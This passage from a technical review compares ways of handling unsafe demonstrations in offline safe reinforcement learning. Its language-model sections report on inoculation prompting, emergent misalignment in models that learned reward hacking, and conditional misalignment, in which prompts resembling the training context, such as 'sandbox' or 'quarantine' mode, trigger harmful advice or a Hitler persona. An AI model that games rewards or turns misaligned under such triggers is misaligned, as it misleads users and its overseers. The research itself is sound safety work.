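Training pushes down the first term, the average reward of the undesirable behaviour, and pushes up the second, the policy's own average reward. H(π) measures how varied the policy's actions are, and ψ(r) is a penalty that regulates the rewards. Minimising the expression is equivalent to maximising a statistical distance from the undesirable behaviour, with a bonus for varied actions. UNIQ's final objective is not convex, unlike ContraDICE's.

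A small undesirable set gives a poor estimate of E_bad[r], so UNIQ estimates this value from the unlabelled set, weighting each step by how much more common it is in the undesirable data. UNIQ then trains the policy by behaviour cloning on the unlabelled set, giving more weight to actions that score higher under the learned reward.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on four navigation tasks, with 1,600 unsafe trajectories in the unlabelled set and 1,600, 400 or 100 safe ones. The table shows return and cost with 400 safe trajectories.

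| Task | Cost limit | Clone of the log | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Safe demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 25 | 27.1 / 48.8 | 27.0 / 46.8 | 23.4 / 27.1 | 25.3 / 22.3 |
| Car robot, Goal | 25 | 34.1 / 52.0 | 33.5 / 50.5 | 27.9 / 31.0 | 25.7 / 21.0 |
| Point robot, Button | 25 | 29.2 / 118.7 | 28.8 / 114.6 | 10.3 / 19.1 | 15.6 / 24.4 |
| Car robot, Button | 50 | 21.0 / 191.4 | 21.4 / 198.1 | 5.1 / 65.8 | 4.1 / 51.6 |

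UNIQ stayed within the cost limit in five of the twelve combinations of task and dataset, while none of the five other methods did so in any. Individual episodes can still be dangerous when the average cost is low. On the Point robot's Goal task with 1,600 safe trajectories, UNIQ's average cost was 23.5, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 101.

Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that the quality of the unlabelled data affects UNIQ's performance, although they argue that it should not because the weights correct for it. On the Car robot's Button task, UNIQ's cost rose from 35.9 with 1,600 safe trajectories to 144.0 with 100, and with 100 it exceeded the limit on all four tasks. This is probably because the policy learns by cloning the unlabelled set, which then contains few safe actions to copy.

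Hoang and colleagues came closest to testing the case against deletion directly when they varied the number of undesirable trajectories from 25 to 500 on two navigation tasks. Costs generally fell as the number grew. UNIQ reached a lower cost than a clone trained only on safe demonstrations, which they attribute to the clone having no examples of what to avoid. Extra caution could also explain part of the difference, since UNIQ earned a third less reward than the safe demonstrators on the Point robot's Button task.

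### TraC: sorting and contrasting

*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) assumes that the operator knows the total reward and cost of every trajectory. Its method, TraC, labels the safe trajectories with the highest rewards as desirable, and labels all unsafe trajectories and the safe ones with the lowest rewards as undesirable. A safe but slow driver who arrives twenty minutes late could therefore get the same label as one who runs red lights.

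TraC first clones the whole dataset to get a reference policy, π_ref. It then trains a new policy π, starting from the reference, and gives each trajectory the score

score(τ) = β Σ γ^t log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)]

where β is a scaling constant and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A positive score means roughly that the new policy is more likely than the reference to act as the trajectory does. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the loss is −log σ(score) for a desirable trajectory and −log(1 − σ(score)) for an undesirable one.

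This solves the problem of the unlimited penalty. The slope of the second loss is σ(score), which is 0.5 at the start of training, when the two policies are identical, and only 0.007 when an undesirable trajectory's score has fallen to −5. The loss therefore has almost no further effect once the policy has clearly moved away from that trajectory.

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks. TraC's average cost was below the budget in all three simulators, and it met the safety rule on every task in BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. Its average rewards were 0.40 in SafetyGymnasium, 0.61 in BulletSafetyGym and 0.53 in MetaDrive, all higher than BC-Safe's.

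BC-Safe is a weak baseline, so TraC's win over it is weak evidence against deletion. Boundary-to-Region, which also discards the unsafe trajectories, earned slightly more reward than TraC in the first two simulators and much more in MetaDrive. Better use of the safe data can therefore close the gap without examples of what to avoid.

TraC's ablations are a more direct test. On three tasks, Gong and colleagues trained it with only the desirable trajectories, only the undesirable ones, or both. Using both worked best, although the desirable trajectories alone gave high rewards and fairly low costs. A policy trained only on what to avoid can escape one kind of failure but fall into another. With only the undesirable trajectories, rewards were very low, and the cost was also very high on one task, in which a simulated ant runs in a circle.

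Results also depend heavily on the reference policy. When Gong and colleagues skipped the initial cloning on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, average reward fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71 times the budget.

### Finding the unsafe step

Someone who marks a trip as unsafe may not say which of its 500 steps was dangerous. Multiple instance learning infers labels for individual items from labels on groups of items, called bags. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise.

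Consider two trips with three steps each, in which each trip is a bag and "positive" means unsafe:

| Trip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Approach the junction | Run the light | Drive on | Unsafe |
| B | Approach the junction | Stop | Drive on | Safe |

Trip B is safe, so all three of its steps are safe. Trip A must contain at least one unsafe step, and running the light is the only step not already known to be safe. This inference fails if two steps always occur together. If everyone who ran the light had also accelerated towards it, we could not tell from the labels which of the two was dangerous.

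An unlabelled log contains no trajectories that are known to be safe, so Burnwal and colleagues change the setup in SafeMIL. They use pairs of bags containing K trajectories each, with one bag drawn from the undesirable set and the other from the unlabelled log. If a fraction p of the log is safe, the second bag contains at least one safe trajectory with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.2 and K = 10, this is 89%.

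A neural network assigns every step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its trips. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, described earlier for comparing clips, to make the undesirable bag score higher than the unlabelled one. Suppose every undesirable trip looks like trip A, while the log is a mixture of A and B. Ignoring discounting, the average difference between the two scores is

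[c(approach) + c(run) + c(drive on)] − [c(approach) + p c(stop) + (1 − p) c(run) + c(drive on)] = p [c(run) − c(stop)]

The shared steps cancel, so training raises the penalty for running the light and lowers the penalty for stopping. The signal is scaled by p, so it is weak when the log contains few safe trips, because the two bags are then almost the same.

SafeMIL fills its bags with segments of trajectories to save computation. Many segments of an unsafe trip are harmless, but if each bag holds enough segments, the undesirable bag should still have the higher average cost. SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled log, giving each trajectory a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total predicted cost. Suppose the predicted cost is 0.9 for running the light and 0.05 for every other step. Trip A then has a total cost of 1.0, and trip B has 0.15. With a temperature of 0.2, B gets about 70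 times the weight of A.

Burnwal and colleagues tested SafeMIL on DSRL tasks and reported that its median safety performance was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's. On three speed-limited tasks (Walker2d, Swimmer and Ant), it outperformed every competing method. Their theory assumes that the undesirable trajectories all have similar costs, which would not hold for a collection that mixes minor infractions with fatal crashes.

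### Behaviour that good and bad drivers share

Training a policy to avoid a whole trip because the driver ran one red light could also teach it to avoid the ordinary driving in the rest of that trip. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge in their UNIQ paper that undesirable trajectories can contain good actions, and they leave extracting those actions to future work.

The usual reply is that these methods learn from the differences between the two kinds of trip. In SafeMIL, the steps that both kinds share cancel out. SafeDICE subtracts ordinary driving from the log only in proportion to the bad drivers' share of the log, so the good drivers' ordinary driving remains. In TraC, ordinary steps appear in both the desirable and undesirable sets, so training makes them both more and less likely, and the two effects partly offset each other.

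This reply holds only if good and bad drivers clearly differ somewhere. Suppose bad drivers always overtake a parked lorry, good drivers overtake it half the time and otherwise wait, and the two groups contribute equally to the log. Overtaking then makes up 75% of the log and 100% of the undesirable set. If this were the only difference between the groups, SafeDICE would set α to 0.75 instead of the true 0.5. The same kind of overestimate ruled out the dangerous drug, but here it would make the subtraction remove all overtaking, and the policy would wait behind the lorry indefinitely.

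Jang and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of error, but their proof contains a sign error. Their formula allows an error of at most one third for the lorry, while the actual error is one half. The corrected limit is the smallest value of d_P/d_N, which is how often good drivers take an action in a given state divided by how often bad drivers do. If the bad drivers also run red lights and the good ones never do, the smallest value is zero and α is exactly right. One unmistakable violation in the undesirable set is therefore enough to protect the shared behaviour if the classifier estimates the frequencies accurately.

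### Failures missing from the set

The other main objection is that a policy learns to avoid only the kinds of failure it has been shown. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 logged drivers ran a red light and another 50 tailgated, but the undesirable set contains only red-light runners. SafeDICE subtracts the red-light runners and treats the remaining 950 drivers as good. The tailgaters' share rises from 5% to 5.3%, so the policy tailgates slightly more often than a plain clone would.

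Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE in a small grid world where the labelled and unlabelled bad demonstrations came from the same two unsafe policies but in different proportions. SafeDICE still avoided both kinds of unsafe behaviour, so the labelled demonstrations do not have to match the proportions of failures in the unlabelled data. The test did not include any kind of failure that was missing from the labelled demonstrations.

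Adding good examples gives some protection. ContraDICE would give tailgating a low weight if the good drivers never did it, even if the undesirable set contained no tailgaters. But it would also give the recovery from the skid a low weight if no good driver had ever skidded. TraC avoids this problem by counting every trajectory over budget as undesirable, whatever the violation. This requires the measured total cost of every trajectory in the log, which is the same information BC-Safe needs to delete the unsafe ones.

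## The case for keeping unsafe data with a label

A policy can train on unsafe trips without copying them if it also receives a label that separates them from safe ones. Suppose the 950 trips that stopped at the junction carry the label "safe", the 50 that ran the light carry the label "unsafe", and the policy takes the label as an extra input. The part of the cloning loss that concerns the junction becomes

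− 950 log π(stop | safe) − 50 log π(go | unsafe)

Given the label, the ideal clone no longer splits its probability between stopping and going. It always stops when the label is "safe" and always goes when the label is "unsafe". If an operator fixes the label at "safe", the clone therefore behaves at this junction as a clone of the filtered log would, without any data being deleted.

Labeling those 50 trips instead of deleting them preserves the useful driving they contain. A driver who ran one light in a trip of 500 steps also merged, braked and parked, and a neural network can learn these skills from every trip because most of its parameters are shared between the two labels. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) similarly argue in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a learner trained only on safe data misses many high-reward steps, while the best policy may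 combine parts of safe and unsafe trajectories into a route that is both safe and fast.

Labeling errors do as much harm as filtering errors. If five of the 50 unsafe trips are labeled "safe", the ideal clone runs the light in 5 of 955 cases, or about 0.5% of the time, even when the operator asks for safe driving. It would run the light at the same rate if a filter had missed those five trips.

### Putting a price on violations

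In simulated control, the label is usually a cost at every step. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the budget κ into a price on that cost. The learner maximises

E[R(τ)] − λ (E[C(τ)] − κ)

and adjusts λ during training. It raises λ while the policy's estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while there is budget to spare.

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, use this price to calculate a weight for every recorded step. The weight w(s, a) is how often the new policy would take action a in state s, divided by how often the log contains it. A penalty with strength α discourages policies that stray far from the log. If the penalty is ½(w − 1)², for example, the best weights are

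w(s, a) = max(0, 1 + e(s, a)/α)

where e(s, a) is the step's advantage after subtracting λ times its cost from its reward.

Suppose half of the logged drivers ran the light, running it has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, stopping has a reward and cost of 0, and α is 1. At λ = 0, running the light has a weight of 1.5 and stopping has a weight of 0.5, so the policy runs it 75% of the time. At λ = 2, the weights swap and the rate falls to 25%. At λ = 3, running the light has a weight of 0. If the limit is an average of 0.25 violations at the junction, λ settles at 2. COptiDICE is therefore a form of down-weighting that bases the weights on measured costs and rewards instead of resemblance to good data.

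COptiDICE has to estimate the policy's cost without running it. Lee and colleagues point out that a reward estimate can be wrong and still useful if it ranks the actions correctly, but the learner compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit, so an underestimate can lead directly to a violation. COptiDICE therefore looks for a slightly altered version of the data that makes the policy's estimated cost as high as possible, and keeps that higher estimate within the limit. Even so, it usually exceeded the limit on the benchmark tasks described earlier.

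### Treating costly actions as worthless

CPQ, the method Xu and colleagues propose, learns to estimate the future reward (Q_r) and future cost (Q_c) of each action in each state. A simpler approach would limit the estimated cost and also require the policy to stay close to the log. Xu and colleagues argue that these requirements can conflict, because a policy that matches a log containing unsafe actions will take some of those actions.

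CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. A separate network learns which actions the log contains in each state, and training pushes Q_c above the cost limit for any action this network finds unusual. The learner then updates its reward estimate with

Q_r(s, a) ← r + γ E[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) · Q_r(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ discounts later rewards. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the estimated cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, so an action that is too costly contributes no future reward. The policy chooses actions by the same rule.

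If the cost limit is 10, and overtaking has an estimated reward of 50 and cost of 12, CPQ values overtaking at 0. Waiting, with a reward of 30 and a cost of 8, keeps its value of 30. But if CPQ overestimates the cost of waiting as 10.5, both actions are valued at 0 and the policy has no basis for choosing between them. This sudden drop to 0 may help explain why CPQ was reckless on some benchmark tasks and almost inactive on others.

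The rule also works only if rewards are never negative, which Xu and colleagues assume. In a task that deducts points for every second of delay, 0 could be the highest value available, and CPQ would favour the actions it is designed to rule out.

### Asking for a cost

CDT, from Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, makes the label an input, as in the junction example. *CORMA* (2026) describes how it works. CDT takes the same inputs as Boundary-to-Region, without the shift: recent states and actions, and the total reward R_t and cost C_t from step t to the end of the episode. It learns to predict the recorded action, with a bonus for keeping its actions varied. At run time, the operator chooses the starting values, and after each action the system subtracts what has just happened:

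R_{t+1} = R_t − r_t and C_{t+1} = C_t − c_t

The operator can therefore change the budget without retraining the model.

C_t also labels each step separately. If a driver runs a light at step 100 of 500 and commits no other violation, C_t is 1 up to that step and 0 for the remaining 400. The model can learn from those 400 steps how to drive when it has no budget left. BC-Safe with a budget of zero would delete the whole trip.

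The weakness is that the operator has to choose a reward and a cost that are possible together. If every trip that earned a reward of 100 had a cost of at least 30, an operator who requests a reward of 100 at a cost of 10 is asking for something no driver did. CDT's loss does not train the model to give up reward rather than exceed the cost target. Su and colleagues also warn that small errors are most dangerous close to the limit. In a simplified driving task that rewarded speed but penalised speeds above 10, a model trained only on driving at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and often broke the limit. Their method learned from the full range of safe speeds and kept a margin below the limit.

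Another remedy combines the cost target with learned estimates like CPQ's. In *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a sequence model with a penalty based on estimated reward and cost. They report that the model consistently outperforms strong baselines across the 38 DSRL tasks and still adapts to new budgets without retraining.

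### Deleting the comparisons that unsafe behaviour wins

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) directly tests what a learner loses without unsafe examples. Its method, PreSa, uses 10,000 pairs of trajectory segments from DSRL tasks. Labels show which segment in each pair earned more reward and whether each segment is safe or unsafe. PreSa trains the policy to make the higher-reward segment of each pair more likely, while a constraint requires the policy to favour safe segments over unsafe ones. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two aims.

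In one experiment, Gong and colleagues deleted every pair whose higher-reward segment was unsafe, even if the other segment was unsafe too. The table compares the results with those from training on random subsets of the pairs, averaged over the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. Cost is shown as a multiple of the budget.

| Pairs used for training | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
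| Random 2,000 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| Random 500 | 0.43 | 1.09 |
| Random 100 | 0.42 | 2.01 |
| Only pairs with a safe winner | 0.05 | 1.77 |

When trained on the filtered pairs, the policy exceeded the budget on three of the eight tasks, compared with one when trained on every pair. It earned almost no reward on three of the five tasks where it stayed within budget. Gong and colleagues conclude that reward information matters even when it comes from unsafe behaviour.

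A shortage of data does not explain the result. On BallRun, where a simulated ball has to run within a speed limit, about a fifth of the segments were safe under the tightest budget. Random pairing should therefore have produced at least 400 pairs in which both segments were safe, and the filter keeps all of these. Yet the safety cost of the policy trained on the filtered pairs was 5.46 times the budget, compared with 1.67 times for a policy trained on only 100 random pairs. A more serious doubt is that the filter may also have removed many of the examples from which PreSa learns to identify unsafe behaviour, since each deleted pair carries safety labels as well as a reward comparison.

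The experiment shows that PreSa needs these comparisons, but other learners can work without them. On the same eight tasks, BC-Safe had almost the same average cost as PreSa and earned more reward, although it was given the total cost of every trajectory. Keeping the unsafe data had a clearer advantage when the only safety information was a label on each segment. A policy cloned from the safe segments alone had an average cost of 2.11 times the budget, compared with 0.81 times for PreSa.

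### Tags and inoculation prompts

With language models, the label can be part of the text. Korbak and colleagues tried this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), marking passages of the training text as good or bad so that a user could later ask the model for good text.

Inoculation prompting, which Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced in 2025, labels only the bad examples. During training, developers add a prompt to these examples that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a particular insecure answer to an ordinary coding question, but a 50% chance when the prompt asks for insecure code. The loss on that answer starts at 4.6 without the prompt and 0.7 with it. Because the prompt already makes the answer much more likely, training on it should change the model's general behaviour less.

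Labeling unsafe data helps reduce the emergent misalignment that training on insecure code can cause. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tan and colleagues reduced it by placing the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure example, a technique called inoculation prompting. The paper also reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in a model that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. MacDiarmid and colleagues used Anthropic's production training methods, and they state that the company has started using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models.

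### Inoculation midtraining

Inoculation prompts use ordinary words that may also appear in later prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a new token to mark a "quarantine" context. The token has no existing meaning that could interfere with other prompts, and developers can block the model from generating it. But because it starts without meaning, it gives the model no information about bad behaviour until the model has learned what it stands for.

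O'Brien and colleagues taught a 120-billion-parameter model the meaning of the quarantine token during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the training that turns a model into an assistant. The model read 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in quarantine and normally everywhere else. After some ordinary assistant training, it trained on over 18,000 examples of dangerous financial, medical and sports advice, with a prompt that placed it in quarantine. The researchers then tested the model without the quarantine token.

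The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same prompts but no special midtraining. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The model also kept harmless features of the training data. When the dangerous advice was in German or Shakespearean English, for example, the model often used the same style in its other answers. Deleting the advice would have removed the style too. But the model could probably already write in these styles, so the test does not show whether it could learn a new skill from unsafe data.

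Ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more than midtraining did, performed about equally well on the broader tests, and preserved some of the styles better. Midtraining did better in one reinforcement learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. The version of midtraining that covered several kinds of unsafe behaviour kept misalignment near its lowest level in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

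The results also depended on the set-up. Increasing the synthetic documents from 10 million to 300 million tokens reduced misalignment, but a further increase to 1.8 billion raised it again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with so many documents, the examples of bad behaviour may outweigh the statement that it belongs only in quarantine. The method was ineffective on a 30-billion-parameter model, while on a 550-billion-parameter model it reduced broad misalignment but had little effect on risky advice.

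### Other prompts can act as the label

The ideal clone at the junction still runs the light whenever it receives the label "unsafe". This is harmless if only the operator can set the label, but a language model may respond the same way to any prompt that resembles the label. Dubiński and colleagues use "conditional misalignment" for harmful behaviour that appears only when the input resembles the context of the bad training examples.

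Researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models also gave misaligned answers when the prompt described a truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. Misbehaviour under the training prompt would prove little, because the models would be following instructions. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers to the truth-seeking and honest prompts, so the inoculated training must have caused the effect.

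In another test, Dubiński and colleagues mixed 90 training examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. Models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten seldom or never claimed to be Hitler without a prompt at test time, but did so almost every time when the training prompt was restored.

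Prompts with a different meaning also brought the persona back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but produced the persona up to 90% of the time in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids the behaviour, often triggered it. A different inoculation prompt, which asked for the kind of answer a well-known 20th-century person might give, worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of the label matters a lot, but developers can learn little from these two examples about how to choose it.

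A legitimate reason for the request does not prevent misalignment either. Earlier research found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users requested for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result with standard questions, but when they presented the questions as class materials, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3% of the time.

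The invented token did not solve the problem. O'Brien and colleagues tested their midtrained model with prompts that omitted the token but mentioned a similar context:

| Prompt at test time | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 21% | 17% |
| Assistant in "sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| Assistant in "simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| Assistant in "quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

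All four prompts produced almost no misalignment before the model trained on dangerous advice. The documents had used ordinary language to give the token its meaning, and the behaviour spread to ordinary words with similar meanings.

These failures are hard to find by testing because a developer has to guess which prompts will trigger them. A better label may make them worse. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Joseph Bejjani (2026), in which the inoculation prompts that best suppressed misalignment were also the strongest triggers when he reused them at test time.

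### On-policy data and reasoning traces

MacDiarmid and colleagues succeeded with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers (on-policy data). Their models also wrote out their reasoning before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether these conditions prevent conditional misalignment.

The researchers used trivia questions with obviously wrong answers, and an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia but truthful, helpful responses to everything else. They trained some models on their own answers and others on answers from a different model. Training a model on its own unfiltered answers would hardly change it, so the researchers discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a". The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

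| Model | Source of the training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, with its reasoning included | 3.1% |

On-policy data roughly halved GPT-4.1's rate, and prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer had any effect. With a longer prompt, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

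Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning acts as a longer inoculation because it gives a harmless explanation for each wrong answer. But most of DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement, from 18.4% to 6.3%, occurred when the reasoning had been removed from the training answers, leaving only empty markers in its place. Including the reasoning lowered the figure further, to 3.1%.

These conditions are hard to meet with a fixed log, because someone else produced the behaviour and rarely recorded the reasons for it. MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a version closer to offline learning. They added a prompt permitting reward hacking to episodes they had already recorded, then fine-tuned a model on them. Dubiński and colleagues report that this model was still misaligned, especially on tests where it had to act as an agent.

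## Small weights or removal, single steps or whole episodes

Removal is down-weighting with the weight set to zero. A weight of 0.1 keeps more of the data and has roughly the same effect as removal at a single decision point, but the effects diverge as episodes get longer, and in some states they are completely different.

### A small weight over a long trip

If w is the weight on the 50 trips that ran the light, the part of the loss that concerns the junction is

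− 950 log π(stop) − 50w log π(go)

and it is smallest at

π(go) = 50w / (950 + 50w)

Setting w to 0.1 lowers the clone's chance of running the light from 5% to 5/955, or about 0.5%. If each episode has 20 such junctions, about 10% of the clone's episodes still contain a violation, compared with 64% at full weight and none after removal. A weight of 0.01 lowers the share of episodes with a violation to about 1%.

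Longer trips need smaller weights, and keeping 99% of trips clean over 1,000 junctions would require a weight of about 0.0002. Haroon and Fleming prove that in their corridor the ratio between the weights on safe and risky steps has to grow in proportion to the number of steps, so any fixed limit on that ratio fails in a long enough corridor. In their simulated data, where 76% of the recorded actions are safe, a ratio of 20 gives the clone a 73% chance of completing 20 steps without a risky action, but almost no chance of completing 1,000. A ratio of 400 raises the chance over 1,000 steps to only about 45%.

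The methods described earlier all limit their weights. DWBC's largest weight is only nine times its smallest. Pandian and Baheri allow weights as low as 0.001. That is low enough for trips with 20 junctions, but about 5% of trips with 1,000 junctions would still include a violation, even with a perfect classifier.

### Where the weight cancels

The junction is a state that safe and unsafe drivers both reach. For any state s, let n_safe(s, a) and n_unsafe(s, a) be the number of times each group took action a there, and let n_safe(s) and n_unsafe(s) be their total visits. The ideal clone is

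π(a | s) = [n_safe(s, a) + w n_unsafe(s, a)] / [n_safe(s) + w n_unsafe(s)]

If no safe driver ever reached s, the first term in each bracket is zero, and the weight cancels:

π(a | s) = w n_unsafe(s, a) / [w n_unsafe(s)] = n_unsafe(s, a) / n_unsafe(s)

Suppose the 50 drivers who ran the light are now in the middle of the junction with traffic coming from the side, and 40 of them accelerate while 10 brake. The clone will accelerate 80% of the time in that state whether these steps have a weight of 1, 0.1 or one in a million. If the steps are removed, the state no longer appears in the loss, and the clone's behaviour there depends on how its network extrapolates from similar states, such as crossing the same junction on green.

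Down-weighting unsafe demonstrations can work better or worse than removing them. If accelerating is the quickest way out of danger, a clone trained on the down-weighted data has learned something that removal would have lost. But if some drivers go far above the speed limit and keep accelerating, and only their trips contain those speeds, a down-weighted clone that drifts over the limit by mistake will copy them and speed up further. A clone trained without those trips might slow down, or it might do something nobody has ever tried.

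The weight also cancels if it depends only on the state, because it then multiplies every action in that state equally. In the corridor, where both actions lead to the same next state, such a weight leaves the chance of a safe action at 76% per step. A step's weight can change the ideal clone only if it depends on the action taken or on where that action led.

### Why weights can fade in large networks

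Real sensor readings are so detailed that hardly any two trips record exactly the same state. A network with enough parameters can treat each recorded step as a separate state with one action. The loss on that step is −w log π(a | s), which is smallest at π(a | s) = 1 for every positive w. The weights can then cancel out across the whole dataset.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, looked for this effect in image classifiers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but their influence had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test picture. Networks with the same weights but different random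 starting points agreed 78% of the time, so changing the weights made no more difference than changing the starting point.

The explanation comes from a proof for linear models. Let m measure how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary between the classes, and let c be the overall scale of the network's outputs. Once the network fits an example well, its loss is about exp(−cm), so the weighted loss is

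w exp(−cm) = exp(−[cm + log(1/w)])

A weight of 0.1 therefore has the same effect as adding 2.3 to cm. When a network can fit every example, training keeps reducing the loss by increasing c, so the fixed addition of 2.3 matters less and less. Eventually the nearest examples on each side determine the boundary, regardless of their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explains why the effect of the weights fades, based on this tendency of gradient descent to favour wide margins.

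Byrd and Lipton found several conditions under which weights keep some of their effect:

- **Early stopping.** The weights matter until long after the network fits its training data perfectly. Practitioners usually train the language model BERT for three or four passes on a new task, but the most heavily weighted versions took over 100 passes to settle.
- **L2 regularisation.** This penalty on large parameters stops c from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, has no such penalty and did not preserve the effect.
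- **Batch normalisation.** In one type of network, the weights still had an effect after 1,000 passes if the network rescaled its internal signals in this way. The effect vanished without the rescaling, for reasons that Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain.

None of these gives the operator direct control over the weights' effect. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that how much of that effect L2 regularisation and batch normalisation restore depends on settings unrelated to the weights. A weight of 0.1 can therefore have a strong effect or almost none, depending on when training stops.

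Deleting examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the pictures of one animal, the network predicted the other animal more often, and reducing the weight on the larger class by the same factor did not correct this shift. They also reversed 5% of the labels in each class, which is closer to a contaminated log. The weights still made little difference, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

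These experiments involved classifying pictures and sentences, not cloning behaviour. Weights clearly still had an effect in some of the cloning experiments described earlier, where importance weighting roughly doubled the pooled clone's score. Those policies probably did not fit every recorded action exactly. The risk that weights lose their effect should be greatest when a large model trains for many passes on a few demonstrations. An operator can check for this without running the policy, by looking at the probability the model gives to the unsafe actions in the down-weighted trips. If that probability is close to 1, the weight is no longer suppressing those actions.

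### Weighting and filtering whole episodes

Direct comparisons give mixed results, partly because their filters delete very different amounts of data. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared weighting trajectories by return with keeping only the top 10%. Their policy takes a target return as input, and they also trained it to stay close to recorded actions when the target is higher than any return in the data. The weight falls exponentially as a trajectory's return drops below the best return. A trajectory at the 90th percentile gets about 37% of the best one's weight, before an adjustment for how common its return is.

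Both methods improved the policy on simulated running tasks, but filtering helped less, and its results varied more between training runs when the target return was high. Nguyen and colleagues argue that both methods shift the training data towards good behaviour, but the filter discards nine-tenths of it. The tests by Hong and colleagues described earlier also found a top-10% filter less reliable than weights. Both comparisons concern low-quality data, where occasionally copying a slow driver only wastes time, but even a small chance of copying a driver who runs red lights is more serious.

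A recent language-model experiment favoured removal. In *Filter, Then Reweight*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on its own answers to maths problems, with a larger model as its teacher. The teacher scored each answer by the average log-probability it gave to the answer's tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A low score meant that the teacher was unlikely to write such an answer, so its guidance on that answer was less trustworthy. The method deleted the lowest-scoring answers in each batch, then gave more weight to tokens where the teacher was confident and the small model was unsure.

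| Share of answers deleted | Average score on eight maths tests |
|---|---|
| None | 58.99 |
| Worst 10% | 58.53 |
| Worst 20% | 60.83 |
| Worst 30% | 58.75 |
| Worst 40% | 58.08 |

Deleting the worst 20% of answers was the only deletion that beat deleting nothing. If those answers were harmful, deleting 10% should have helped somewhat, but it lowered the score slightly. The peak at 20% could be largely luck. Li and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between training runs, and changing other settings moved the average by similar amounts without a clear pattern. For example, as they increased the effect of the teacher's confidence on the token weights, the score rose from 58.23 to 60.83, fell to 59.39, and rose again to 60.64.

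They also tested every combination of deleting or weighting whole answers and selecting or weighting tokens:

| Treatment of whole answers | Tokens weighted | Tokens selected |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 20% deleted | 60.83 | 58.23 |
| Worst answers down-weighted | 58.68 | 58.55 |

Li and colleagues conclude that bad answers need to be deleted, because their influence adds up over training even when they are down-weighted, but that tokens should be weighted rather than cut. The first row supports their conclusion about tokens. Deleting bad answers, however, beat down-weighting them by two points only when tokens were weighted, and did 0.3 points worse when tokens were selected. The setting also differs from offline learning, because the student writes new answers throughout training and can replace those the filter deletes.

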